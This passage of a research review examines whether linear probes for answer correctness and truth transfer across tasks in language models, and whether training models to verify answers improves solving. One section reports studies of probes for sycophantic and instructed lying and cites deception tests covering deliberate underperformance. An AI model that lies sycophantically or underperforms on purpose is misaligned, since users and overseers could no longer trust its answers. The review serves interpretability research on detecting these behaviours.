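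Fitting a probe on one dataset may not identify the shared direction, since many directions separate right from wrong answers equally well there. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes fitted only on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common falsehoods, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Fitting probes on three datasets together raised transfer to another dataset by 23 to 42 percentage points in the instruction-tuned models with reported gains. The models had not changed, so transfer was poor at first because the probes had not found a direction that worked across datasets. We could test the nested account of Kumaran and colleagues in the same way, by adding data from a third task when fitting the trivia probe. If the trivia representation contains the general feature, the new probe should score much higher than 0.587 when transferred to inference.

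### Does the model use the signal?

To find out whether the model uses the information that the probe reads, Kumaran and colleagues turned to activation patching, in which researchers corrupt part of a network's input and then restore the original activations at one place to see whether the behaviour returns. They measured the behaviour by

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers accepted),

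where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

On 1,000 trivia questions, replacing the answer in the verification prompt with an average over many answers reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations afterwards at the line break, at layer 30 only, was enough to raise d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74 per cent of the loss. Restoring the activations one token later had no effect, even though a probe can read the verdict equally well there. So information that a probe can read is not always enough to influence the verdict.

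The line break is not necessary, however. Replacing its activations with an average in an otherwise intact run made no real difference to d′. Replacing those of the last answer token at layer 27 reduced d′ to 0.82, and replacing both reduced it to 0.31. The two positions seem to carry some of the same information, so each can substitute for the other. The results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B.

This is good evidence that the model's assessment of its answer passes through these tokens. It is weaker evidence about the probes, because patching restores all 5,376 activations at once and the probe's direction may not be the part that matters. A direction can also detect errors without controlling them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) pushed seven models along directions that separated true from false answers and corrected no errors.

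More importantly for the nested account, Kumaran and colleagues patched activations only on trivia, in both models, so they did not test whether a model uses the same signal on both tasks. One test would be to delete the inference probe's direction while Gemma checks trivia answers. If the nested account is right, Gemma's trivia verdicts should get worse.

### The verdict and the truth

Most other studies of error probes label each answer by whether it was right. A probe based on these labels may still track the model's own verdict on the answer, since a model usually accepts its right answers and rejects at least some of its wrong ones. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated correctness from the model's verdict by looking at right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it accepted.

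Lu tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film casts. For each question, Lu sampled eight answers, picked one right and one wrong, and kept the pair only if the model gave a confident verdict on both. Lu then computed one direction in the activations for the verdict and another for correctness, and tested each on cases from the other subject where the verdict was wrong. The verdict direction transferred above chance both ways in all four models. The correctness direction fell below chance every time, so it tended to rank wrong answers the model had accepted above right answers it had rejected. Even a probe trained only on correctness labels tracked the verdict in all eight comparisons.

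These cases are deliberately unusual, and a correctness probe would look much better on ordinary questions, where the verdict and the truth mostly agree. The study still helps explain why the inference probe of Kumaran and colleagues worked on trivia, since the verdict seems to be what transfers most readily. It does not show whether one-way transfer is typical of verdict probes. Transfer was above chance in both directions in Lu's experiment, but 0.934 and 0.587 are also both above chance.

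### The reverse pattern for trivia and mathematics

An earlier study found a case in which trivia was the better source for transfer, although it should generally be a poor one if trivia representations are rich and specialised. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether answers were actually correct, using ten datasets and four models from the Mistral and Llama families. They took activations from the answer itself, where the signal was strongest, and tested every pair of datasets in both directions. Transfer was limited overall, but probes generalised from TriviaQA to mathematics problems without a matching effect in the other direction, which they could not explain.

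The asymmetry may come partly from the amount of training data. The mathematics dataset had about 2,000 training examples and TriviaQA had 10,000, so training on mathematics was less likely to separate a general signal from accidental ones. The method of comparison may also have contributed. For each target dataset, Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that gave the best results on that target, then trained the probes for all other datasets on activations from there. The two directions of transfer between trivia and mathematics may therefore have been measured at different layers or tokens.

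They also use an unusual score, the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that consistently ranks wrong answers above right ones counts as a success. This is reasonable for testing whether two tasks share a direction at all, but a shared direction with opposite meanings in the two tasks is poor evidence that one ability contains the other.

Much of the transfer they found may not require a shared internal signal for truth. A simple baseline, the lowest score that the model gave to any token of its answer, did about as well as the transferred probe on most pairs. In the Mistral model for which they show the full matrix, this baseline scored 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on mathematics, while probes fitted on each dataset scored 0.85 and 0.92. The mathematics probe beat the baseline by more, so cues specific to mathematics could have contributed more to its score. If the trivia probe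 relied more on the model's uncertainty, which is informative on both tasks, it would transfer better. This is only a guess, but it would mean that mathematics has the strong task-specific feature and trivia supplies the general one, the opposite of their roles in Gemma.

The matrix also included MNLI, which Orgad and colleagues grouped with common-sense reasoning, while they grouped TriviaQA with factual recall. They saw successful transfer mainly among tasks that require similar skills. This gives some reason to doubt that the strong transfer from inference to trivia in Gemma reflects a shared signal for correctness, although the models and probe positions also differ.

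Later studies differ on how mathematics relates to other tasks. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2025) used activations taken after the question but before the answer, and found that probes fitted on trivia could predict success on other datasets. Jafar and colleagues report that this generalisation was weaker on mathematics. Both findings concern transfer from trivia, so neither shows an asymmetry. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested every pair of 25 tasks in both directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the three arithmetic tasks were the weakest sources, and two of them were also the hardest targets. The three transferred better to one another than to or from any other task. Because transfer was poor in both directions, the arithmetic tasks look like a partly separate group rather than a case of one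 set of features contained within another.

### From plain sums to worked solutions

Nesting seems most plausible when one task is a step in the other. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied such a case in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers and took its activations at the equals sign, just before the result. Some of their detectors used two probes, one for the digit the model was about to write and one for the correct digit, and predicted an error when their outputs differed. Others predicted errors directly. Most of the detectors were right more than 90 per cent of the time on data in which half of the model's answers were wrong.

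They then applied the detectors, without further training, to word problems that the model solved step by step. Accuracy was about 85 per cent, close to the 80 to 90 per cent of detectors trained on the word problems themselves. When Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo the steps a detector had flagged, it corrected up to 11.8 per cent of the real errors and, with most wordings of the request, left every correct step unchanged.

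The result shows that the model represents a sum in much the same way on its own and inside a longer solution. But the conditions favoured transfer, because the word problems required only addition, the model had to write each step as an equation, and the detectors covered only the hundreds digit. Sun and colleagues did not test transfer from the worked solutions back to plain sums, so the result is not evidence of one-way transfer. If detectors trained on the word problems did equally well on plain sums, the simplest conclusion would be that the model uses the same representation in both settings.

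### Medical questions and reading comprehension

Jafar and colleagues measured transfer in both directions and found none. They fitted probes on Gemma-3-4B, a smaller relative of the model that Kumaran and colleagues used, to predict whether its answer would actually be wrong. The probes used activations from before the model began its answer. Nine of the datasets consisted of medical questions, and five tested reading comprehension with a passage that contains the answer.

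Probes performed somewhat worse when transferred, even between datasets of the same type. Over the 72 directed pairs of medical datasets, transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.558, compared with 0.624 for probes fitted on the target. For the 20 directed pairs of reading datasets, the averages were 0.709 and 0.759. These averages combine both directions of every pair, and the results for individual medical pairs ranged from 0.378 to 0.808.

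Transfer disappeared between the two types. Probes from medical questions scored 0.500 on average on reading comprehension (95 per cent interval 0.443 to 0.560), and probes from reading comprehension scored 0.489 on medical questions (0.440 to 0.537). Scores on some individual targets differed considerably from chance, but the highest, 0.739, came from a medical dataset with only eight wrong answers in its test set.

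Overfitting explains part of the drop in performance between datasets of the same type. Jafar and colleagues trained probes on all the datasets of a type except one, then tested them on the one left out. When the probes used a random 250 activations instead of all 2,560, the average score rose from 0.627 to 0.677 on medical questions and from 0.763 to 0.788 on reading comprehension. Discarding activations cannot add information, so the full probes must have been relying on incidental features of their training datasets. Choosing activations more carefully did not restore transfer between medical questions and reading comprehension.

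Many activations were also higher for wrong answers in one medical dataset and lower for them in another. Jafar and colleagues ranked activations by how consistently they separated right from wrong answers, regardless of which had the higher values. Only about a tenth of the top 250 differed in the same direction in all the source datasets. A probe that relies on the others will rank answers backwards on some targets. Two tasks can therefore involve the same activations and still not transfer, so weak transfer in one direction is poor evidence that the source lacks the relevant features.

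## Probe studies of truth and lying across domains

A broader dispute is whether a language model uses one internal direction to separate true from false statements on every subject, or a different direction for each. Nesting, where one subject's features are a proper subset of another's, requires something in between, because the two subjects must share some features but not all.

### One truth direction or many

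Early results gave some support to the idea that models represent truth along a single direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, credit Marks and Tegmark with showing that probes for true and false statements carry over between topics and sentence structures. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested a much wider range of tasks. A probe fitted only on TruthfulQA classified 82.3 per cent of held-out answers from that benchmark correctly, but averaged 54.4 per cent on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50 per cent. When they fitted probes on more than 40 datasets, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task rose to about 70 per cent. About ten examples per dataset were enough, so the variety of datasets seems to have mattered more than the number of examples.

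In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted probes on seven question sets to predict whether Qwen 2.5 7B's answers were correct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes transferred among sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly not to or from biology and mathematics. A probe fitted on six sets also did much worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on the seventh itself.

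They then fitted probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that the remaining weights overlapped by less than 15 per cent for most pairs of probes. I find this less convincing than the failures of transfer. When several activations carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily, so two probes can use different activations to measure the same thing.

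Transfer also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B but beat chance on all six in the far more capable Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are partly right. They propose that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in only one, and many in between.

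The researchers collected true and false statements of five types: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical, logical, fictional (facts about invented worlds) and ethical. The ethical type had 4,000 examples, and the others had about 1,200 each. The researchers also built two datasets of lies.

For sycophantic lying, the model answered science and mathematics questions, then answered them again after a supposed expert had suggested an answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the expert's. In the control cases, the expert suggested the answer the model had already given.

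For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and was followed by true and false statements. Ying and colleagues counted the *true* statements as lies because those statements went against what the user expected.

The main experiments used layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with activations averaged over the reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes for the five ordinary types of truth transferred well to one another, with an AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical truth. They transferred less evenly to three existing tests of deception, which cover role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Probes from other domains scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying. A single probe fitted on all ten domains did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe.

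### Comparing the two directions

Probes transfer poorly both to and from sycophantic lying. A probe fitted on sycophantic lying scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and probes fitted on ordinary truth scored 0.62 on sycophancy. The two results come from slightly different settings, but they show no sign of one-way transfer. Both kinds of probe did very well on their own domains, so a limit on how well probes can do in either domain can't explain the low scores.

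The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, so it rated a false statement as more honest than a true one 72 per cent of the time. With 600 true and 600 false statements, the sampling error is only about 0.015, so the probe must be responding to something related to truth. Reversing its sign would turn 0.28 into 0.72, which is higher than the scores for transfer to or from sycophancy.

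The labels probably explain most of the reversal. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth in the expectation-inverted data would learn to classify true statements as lies, so it would score 0 on ordinary truth. A probe that tracked whether a statement matched the user's expectations should score above 0.5, since users ordinarily expect true statements. The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe relied more on literal truth than on expectations. This score is therefore evidence of a shared feature, and if Ying and colleagues had labelled the same statements by literal truth, they would have found moderate positive transfer.

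Poulis and colleagues found a more extreme reversal in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe fitted on statements that a city is in a country was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, but scored close to 0 on statements that a city is *not* in a country. A feature that represents whether the city and country match would produce this result, because a match makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. In the middle layers, the probe transferred well. A transfer matrix from a single layer, such as layer 33, may therefore miss asymmetries in other layers or include some specific to that layer.

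The asymmetry of the expectation-inverted result is harder to judge. The 0.55 for transfer in the other direction summarises both kinds of lying, so the score on expectation-inverted lying alone could be below 0.5. If it is above 0.5, the tasks must differ in more than their features. With well-fitted probes and the same normally distributed noise in both tasks, the two scores always fall on the same side of chance, because the sign of the same overlap between the tasks determines whether each is above or below it. The expectation-inverted dataset also had only about 600 examples, so its probe may have been less well fitted than the others.

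### Why similarity between probes does not explain asymmetry

The cosine between two probes is symmetric, so it cannot explain one-way transfer. It also predicts transfer poorly in general. Ying and colleagues found cosines near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Their activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100, so nearly orthogonal probes could still rank the statements in a similar order. This weakens Azizian and colleagues' argument that orthogonal probes indicate separate representations of truth, but not their finding that transfer often fails.

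Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to directions along which the target's activations vary:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) ).

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target's activations, which records how much they vary, separately and together. This measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

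The measure can differ between directions because Σ comes from the target. Assuming equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it differs in the earlier example, where task A uses only the feature g and task B uses both g and s.

| Transfer | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| B to A | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The Mahalanobis cosine correctly identifies the direction of the asymmetry but doesn't explain it. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) shows why the measure tracks AUROC so closely. For balanced classes and normally distributed scores, both depend on how far apart the source probe places the target's two classes, relative to the noise. As this separation grows, both level off in similar ways, so their relationship is nearly linear. Computing the cosine also requires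 a probe fitted on labelled target data, and anyone with such data could test the source probe on it directly.

A version of the measure that uses only the variation within classes is more useful for questions about containment. The covariance Σ also includes the distance between the target's two classes. Without that distance, the measure becomes the share of the best possible separation, which was 32 per cent in both directions in the example. This version accounted for only 83 per cent of the variation in AUROC on the real data, but a difference between its values in the two directions would be more interesting, because it could not come merely from one target being easier to classify.

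### Do general and specific directions coexist?

Ying and colleagues' main evidence for a general truth direction is the probe fitted on all ten domains. But that probe had training examples from every domain they tested it on, so it might have combined ten unrelated features. Suppose each domain has its own feature, which separates true from false statements by 10 standard deviations of noise and carries no information about truth in the other domains. A probe that weights all ten features equally would separate true from false statements by 10/√10 = 3.16 standard deviations in every domain, for an AUROC of 0.99. A probe fitted on any one domain would still have an AUROC of 0.5 on the others.

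Azizian and colleagues made a similar observation but drew the opposite conclusion. A probe fitted on all seven of their question sets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, which they took as further evidence that the directions were orthogonal. A probe's success on the domains it was fitted on cannot show whether those domains share features. The strong transfer among ordinary types of truth is better evidence that they do, because a probe fitted only on definitions could not have learned features specific to empirical facts.

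To separate directions shared across domains from those specific to one, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logic to 100 per cent on insider trading. After also removing directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they fitted new probes on each domain separately. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but mostly near chance on the others.

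This seems to be only weak evidence against strict nesting. If definitional truth used a proper subset of the features of empirical truth, no direction should work for definitions and fail for empirical facts. But with 8,192 activations and about 1,200 statements per dataset, a probe will almost always fit some peculiarity of the dataset, perhaps in its wording. The test would therefore probably reject strict nesting for almost any two datasets, even if most of the useful features were nested.

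Ying and colleagues also used an erasure method called LEACE to remove one type of truth at a time. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from detecting a chosen label. New probes fitted on the other domains kept their near-perfect scores on those domains, but transferred to some domains and failed on others. This shows that different pairs of domains share different directions. It does not rule out nesting, because LEACE removes only one direction for a true-or-false label. In the two-feature example, erasing B would lower A's own AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.84, even though B uses every feature that A uses.

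Finally, they fitted a model that divides the activations into subspaces, each shared by a particular set of domains. It assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains, such as one for ethical, definitional and logical truth. This pattern is quite different from a hierarchy, since two domains can share a good deal without either containing the other. However, the fitting method favours sharing because it penalises the total capacity of all subspaces, and a subspace that serves six domains adds no more to the penalty than one of the same size that serves a single domain.

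The same model shows how one-way transfer can arise without nesting. It predicts transfer from A to B by summing how much A's probe relies on each subspace the two domains share. Those subspaces are the same whichever way the transfer runs, so any asymmetry comes from one probe relying on them more than the other. A graded arrangement of directions, from general to specific, therefore allows nesting in some pairs of domains and one-way transfer without nesting in others.

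The model also may not use the general direction. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to Llama 3.1 8B's activations as it processed 1,024 factual questions. On average, the domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5 per cent, and the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. The effects are small, and testing on factual questions favoured the directions fitted on facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers.

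### How post-training changes the geometry

Ying and colleagues compared base versions of several models, which are trained to predict text, with chat versions, which are trained further to behave as assistants. Probes fitted on ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions of the probes were also less similar in the chat models. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

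Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Pandey trained two models to be less sycophantic, reducing the behaviour by 93 per cent in one and 46 per cent in the other, but transfer between probes for sycophancy and factual falsehood stayed within 0.05 AUROC of its original level. Sycophancy can therefore change a great deal without a corresponding change in the geometry, although post-training might still have affected both when it first made the models sycophantic.

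Tasks may also share components even when probes transfer weakly between them. In twelve models, Pandey ranked attention heads by how strongly their output differed between true and false statements, and again by how strongly it differed between correct and wrong opinions stated by a user. In the median model, 67 per cent of the top heads were the same in both rankings. The same heads can write different directions for different tasks, and a probe fitted on one task may then miss what the tasks have in common.

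### Knowledge of truth and the disposition to be honest

Honesty requires a model to know what is true and to be disposed to say it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise counts a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false. The probes for ordinary truth measure this knowledge, which is a matter of competence. Ying and colleagues wrote the statements into the model's replies, so the model did not choose between honesty and dishonesty. Even the ethical examples test whether the model can recognise a correct moral judgement, which it could do without being disposed to act on that judgement.

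A model can also learn to distinguish true statements from false ones without any training in honesty. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) shows in a simplified setting that this distinction helps a network predict text in which true statements tend to occur together. A conflict between a truth probe and a model's answer does not prove that the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) identifies other ways such conflicts can arise.

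The sycophancy probes come closer to testing values, because the model chose its own reply. But the model agreed with the user in both the lies and the control cases, so the probe cannot have worked by detecting agreement. It may have detected a conflict with the model's original answer, which would still depend partly on what the model knows. How the model responds to that conflict seems at least partly separate from its knowledge. When Pandey silenced the shared attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, sycophantic agreement rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy in judging facts rose only from 69 to 70 per cent.

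*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) tries more directly to connect such probes to character. It derives a few directions from a model's activations as the model plays different roles, and the first direction separates harmful from harmless personas. Probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better when they used only these directions. This might mean that both behaviours draw on a broader representation of character. But part of the benefit may come from giving the probe fewer dimensions to overfit, since Jafar and colleagues improved the transfer of their error probes just by restricting them to 250 random activations.

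## Training experiments on producing answers and checking them

Probes leave a model unchanged, so they cannot show whether learning one skill improves another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* by training copies of the same models on the same mathematics problems, rewarding some for correct answers and others for correct verdicts on their own answers. They report that learning to check makes a model better at solving, but learning to solve does not make it better at checking. This asymmetry might mean that checking an answer involves solving the problem, although the two kinds of training had nearly the same effect in the largest model.

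### Rewards for answers and rewards for verdicts

Both kinds of training use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Here the model makes eight attempts at each prompt. Each attempt earns a reward r, and its advantage is

A = (r − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If all eight attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

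In answer training, the prompt is a problem, and a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. In verdict training, the model first answers problems itself, and the program labels each answer right or wrong. The model then receives a problem with one of its own answers, reasons about it and gives a verdict. The reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. Chen and colleagues discard problems that the model always gets wrong and put equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch. Otherwise, a weak model could get most of the rewards by judging every answer wrong.

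The experiments used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained for 1,000 steps with 128 prompts per step. The models were then tested on solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks and on judging solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

### Transfer in both directions

| Model | Solving after answer training | Solving after verdict training | Verdicts before training | Change after answer training | Change after verdict training |
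|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.58 | +0.37 | +16.73 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.82 | −4.63 | +5.87 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.46 | +4.38 | +5.04 |

Scores are percentages correct, and changes are in percentage points. Models trained on verdicts solved problems about as well as models trained on answers. The differences between their average scores are small compared with the differences on single benchmarks. For the 7B model, answer training scored 6.4 points higher than verdict training on the 2025 AIME competition and 3.1 points lower on the 2024 one. Each competition has only 30 questions.

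Training on answers barely improved the smallest model's verdicts and made the 3B model's verdicts worse. In the 7B model, it produced 87 per cent of the gain from training on verdicts directly, so the asymmetry almost vanished. The asymmetry may fade as models grow, but the effect of answer training does not change steadily with size, and three models from one family are too few to tell.

Accuracy also depends on how often a model says "yes". *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DeepSeek model whose solutions were judged gets 94 per cent of the MATH500 benchmark right. Unless the test set was balanced between right and wrong solutions, a model could therefore raise its score just by accepting more of them. A measure such as d′, which Kumaran and colleagues used for Gemma's verdicts, would separate this from a better ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

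### Shorter reasoning and recovery from mistakes

The models trained on verdicts also wrote shorter solutions, averaging 1,227 tokens against 1,604 in the 1.5B model, 1,936 against 3,273 in the 3B model, and 1,152 against 4,458 in the 7B model. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model better at checking itself avoids pointless checks.

A comparison with the untrained 7B model, however, doesn't show that verdict training improved solving. *VeriThinker* reports that the untrained model scores 78.6 per cent on MATH500 and uses 635 tokens per problem. Chen and colleagues report 74.7 per cent and 783 tokens after verdict training, and 70.9 per cent and 2,437 tokens after answer training. Answer training seems to have made the reasoning much longer, while verdict training left its length nearly unchanged. The two papers may have used different prompts or marking rules, so the drop in accuracy after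 training may not be real.

Chen and colleagues compared majority votes among sampled answers from the 1.5B model on four benchmarks. Average accuracy was about 23 per cent before training, 23 per cent after answer training and 25 per cent after verdict training. This suggests that answer training may not have been hard to match in this model, although majority votes can hide gains in the accuracy of single answers.

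A test with planted mistakes gives better evidence that verdict training changes how a model solves problems. Chen and colleagues took solutions to 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include errors. The models then continued from these flawed openings. The model trained on verdicts reached the correct answer substantially more often than the untrained model, while answer training helped only marginally. Verdict training might have taught the model to notice errors, or to discard any work it is given and start again. Testing the models on correct opening steps would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that always starts again would discard those too.

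### Solving as a step in checking

A model can check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. If it does, training it to judge answers also gives it practice at solving problems.

Suppose the model always checks in this way and solves a given problem correctly on only some of its eight attempts. When the answer it receives is right, it says "yes" only if its own solution is right, so it earns rewards on the same attempts as in answer training. When the answer it receives is wrong, it almost always says "no", even if its own solution is also wrong, because two wrong solutions seldom agree. All eight attempts then usually earn the same reward, which teaches the model nothing. With balanced labels, about half of the prompts therefore train the model to solve problems. If 90 per cent of the answers were wrong, only about a tenth of the prompts would.

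This explains how verdict training could improve solving, but not why answer training should fail to improve verdicts. Suppose a model checks an answer by solving the problem again, and solves it correctly with probability p. Its verdicts are then correct with probability p on right answers and nearly 1 on wrong ones, which averages to about (1 + p)/2 if half the answers are right. If answer training raised p from 0.4 to 0.6, verdict accuracy would rise from 0.7 to 0.8. So if checking includes solving, training on either task should improve the other, though answer training should raise verdict accuracy by only half as many points as it raises solving accuracy. This may be what happened in the 7B model, but the smaller models must differ in some way. Perhaps they don't solve the problem again when asked to check an answer.

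Practice at solving problems may not be necessary either. *VeriThinker* trained three models that write long reasoning before they answer. The models read a problem with a worked solution and replied with one fixed sentence if the solution was right and another if it was wrong. They wrote no reasoning, so training could not reinforce any. Yet their average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 3.1 points, and their reasoning became 24 to 34 per cent shorter.

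Swapping the two replies or replacing them with "North" and "South" had a similar effect on one of the models. Random replies did not shorten the reasoning. The model must have benefited from learning to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, whatever words it used for them. This suggests that solving and checking share internal features, which is closer to the nested account than sharing a step would be. But the features used for one task may not include all those used for the other, and the gains in accuracy were small.

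Chen and colleagues alternated between verdict training and answer training, and reached averages of 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 per cent with the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models. This was better than either kind of training alone in the 1.5B and 7B models, but not in the 3B model. If verdict training already taught everything that answer training teaches, adding answer training should not help much.

### Feedback, balance and the habit of saying yes

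The two kinds of training also differ in how often they give useful feedback. Suppose a weak model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time. In about 66 per cent of groups, all eight attempts fail and the model learns nothing. If it judges answers at chance, all eight verdicts earn the same reward in less than 1 per cent of groups. The advantage of verdict training would then shrink as models get better at solving, which fits the small differences of +1.5, +1.0 and −0.5 points. Discarding the problems that a model always gets wrong has a similar effect, because it concentrates verdict training on problems the model can sometimes solve.

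Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained a 7B model on answers and critiques together, with and without balanced labels. Balancing the labels raised the model's verdict accuracy from 74.9 to 78.6 per cent and its solving accuracy from 57.3 to 59.3 per cent. Part of the benefit of verdict training may therefore come from careful data selection.

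Training a model to produce answers may also leave unchanged how readily it says "yes" or "no" when checking them. The model could become better at recognising errors and still accept most answers, because it is never rewarded for its verdicts. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes something similar in very small networks. Rewarding correct answers often reduced one kind of verification error, either rejecting correct steps or accepting wrong ones, but increased the other. This looks more like a change in how readily the networks accept a step than an improvement in telling correct steps from wrong ones.

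Answer training may not improve the model's internal signal for errors either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with about a billion parameters through 13 checkpoints of this training. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, but probes for planted reasoning mistakes stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 AUROC, with no clear change. The gain in accuracy was small, though, so the probe results might not change visibly even if solving problems and detecting errors were closely connected.

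*Guided Verifier* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, used checkpoints from successive stages of answer training to guide the final model. The checkpoints became better at reasoning but not steadily better at verifying, and a model trained specifically to verify outperformed them all. The paper's conclusion that verification is "orthogonal" to reasoning is too strong, because uneven improvement is compatible with a good deal of overlap between the two.

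It would be useful to give an answer-trained model a few hundred examples of correct verdicts. If it quickly matched a verdict-trained model, the original asymmetry would mostly have come from its lack of practice in giving verdicts.

### Other experiments in mathematics

Yang and colleagues also ran the closest test of whether training a model only to judge answers makes it better at solving problems. They used the same problems and the same three sizes of Qwen2.5, but started from base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. After a short introduction to critiques written by GPT-5, some models were trained only to produce answers and others only to write critiques, with rewards based on the final verdict.

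| Model | Solving before training | After critique training | After answer training | Critique gain as a share of answer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 25% |
| 3B | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 31% |
| 7B | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 44% |

Critique training improved solving at every size, which supports the direction that Chen and colleagues found, but it helped far less than answer training did. The choice of starting model probably explains some of the difference. Base models have to learn how to lay out and finish a solution, which answer training teaches directly. Instruction-tuned models have already learned this, so they gain less from answer training.

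Yang and colleagues' main results include verdict scores only for models trained on critiques, so they don't test whether answer training alone improves checking. But training on both tasks produced better verdicts than training on critiques alone (78.6 against 73.8 per cent in the 7B model). Practice at solving problems may therefore improve checking once a model has also practised giving verdicts. We would expect this if answer training improved the underlying ability but not the habit of giving verdicts.

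Critique fine-tuning produces larger gains, but it uses a teacher model. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) introduced the method in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques of 50,000 solutions, which raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8 to 57.1 per cent. Training on GPT-4o's own answers raised it only to 50.4. Shorter critiques, similar in length to ordinary solutions, still raised it to 55.2.

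The comparison with GPT-4o's answers makes it unlikely that a good teacher explains the whole effect, though the average fell to 52.0 with critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini. A critique can also give far more information than a verdict, by explaining where a solution goes wrong and how to correct it.

*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on 600 critiques of solutions to a single problem raised the same model's score from 27.3 to 42.2 per cent on a slightly different set of benchmarks. The baseline may have been too low, since another evaluation put it at 32.2. Reinforcement learning to produce answers to one problem gave a score of 40.2. Training on critiques also improved a 14B model's score (from 27.1 to 36.0) and performance on logic puzzles.

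One problem cannot teach a model much mathematics, so critique training on one problem must mostly have brought out abilities the model already had. Training a model to answer one problem did nearly as well, which makes it harder to argue that checking has a special relation to solving.

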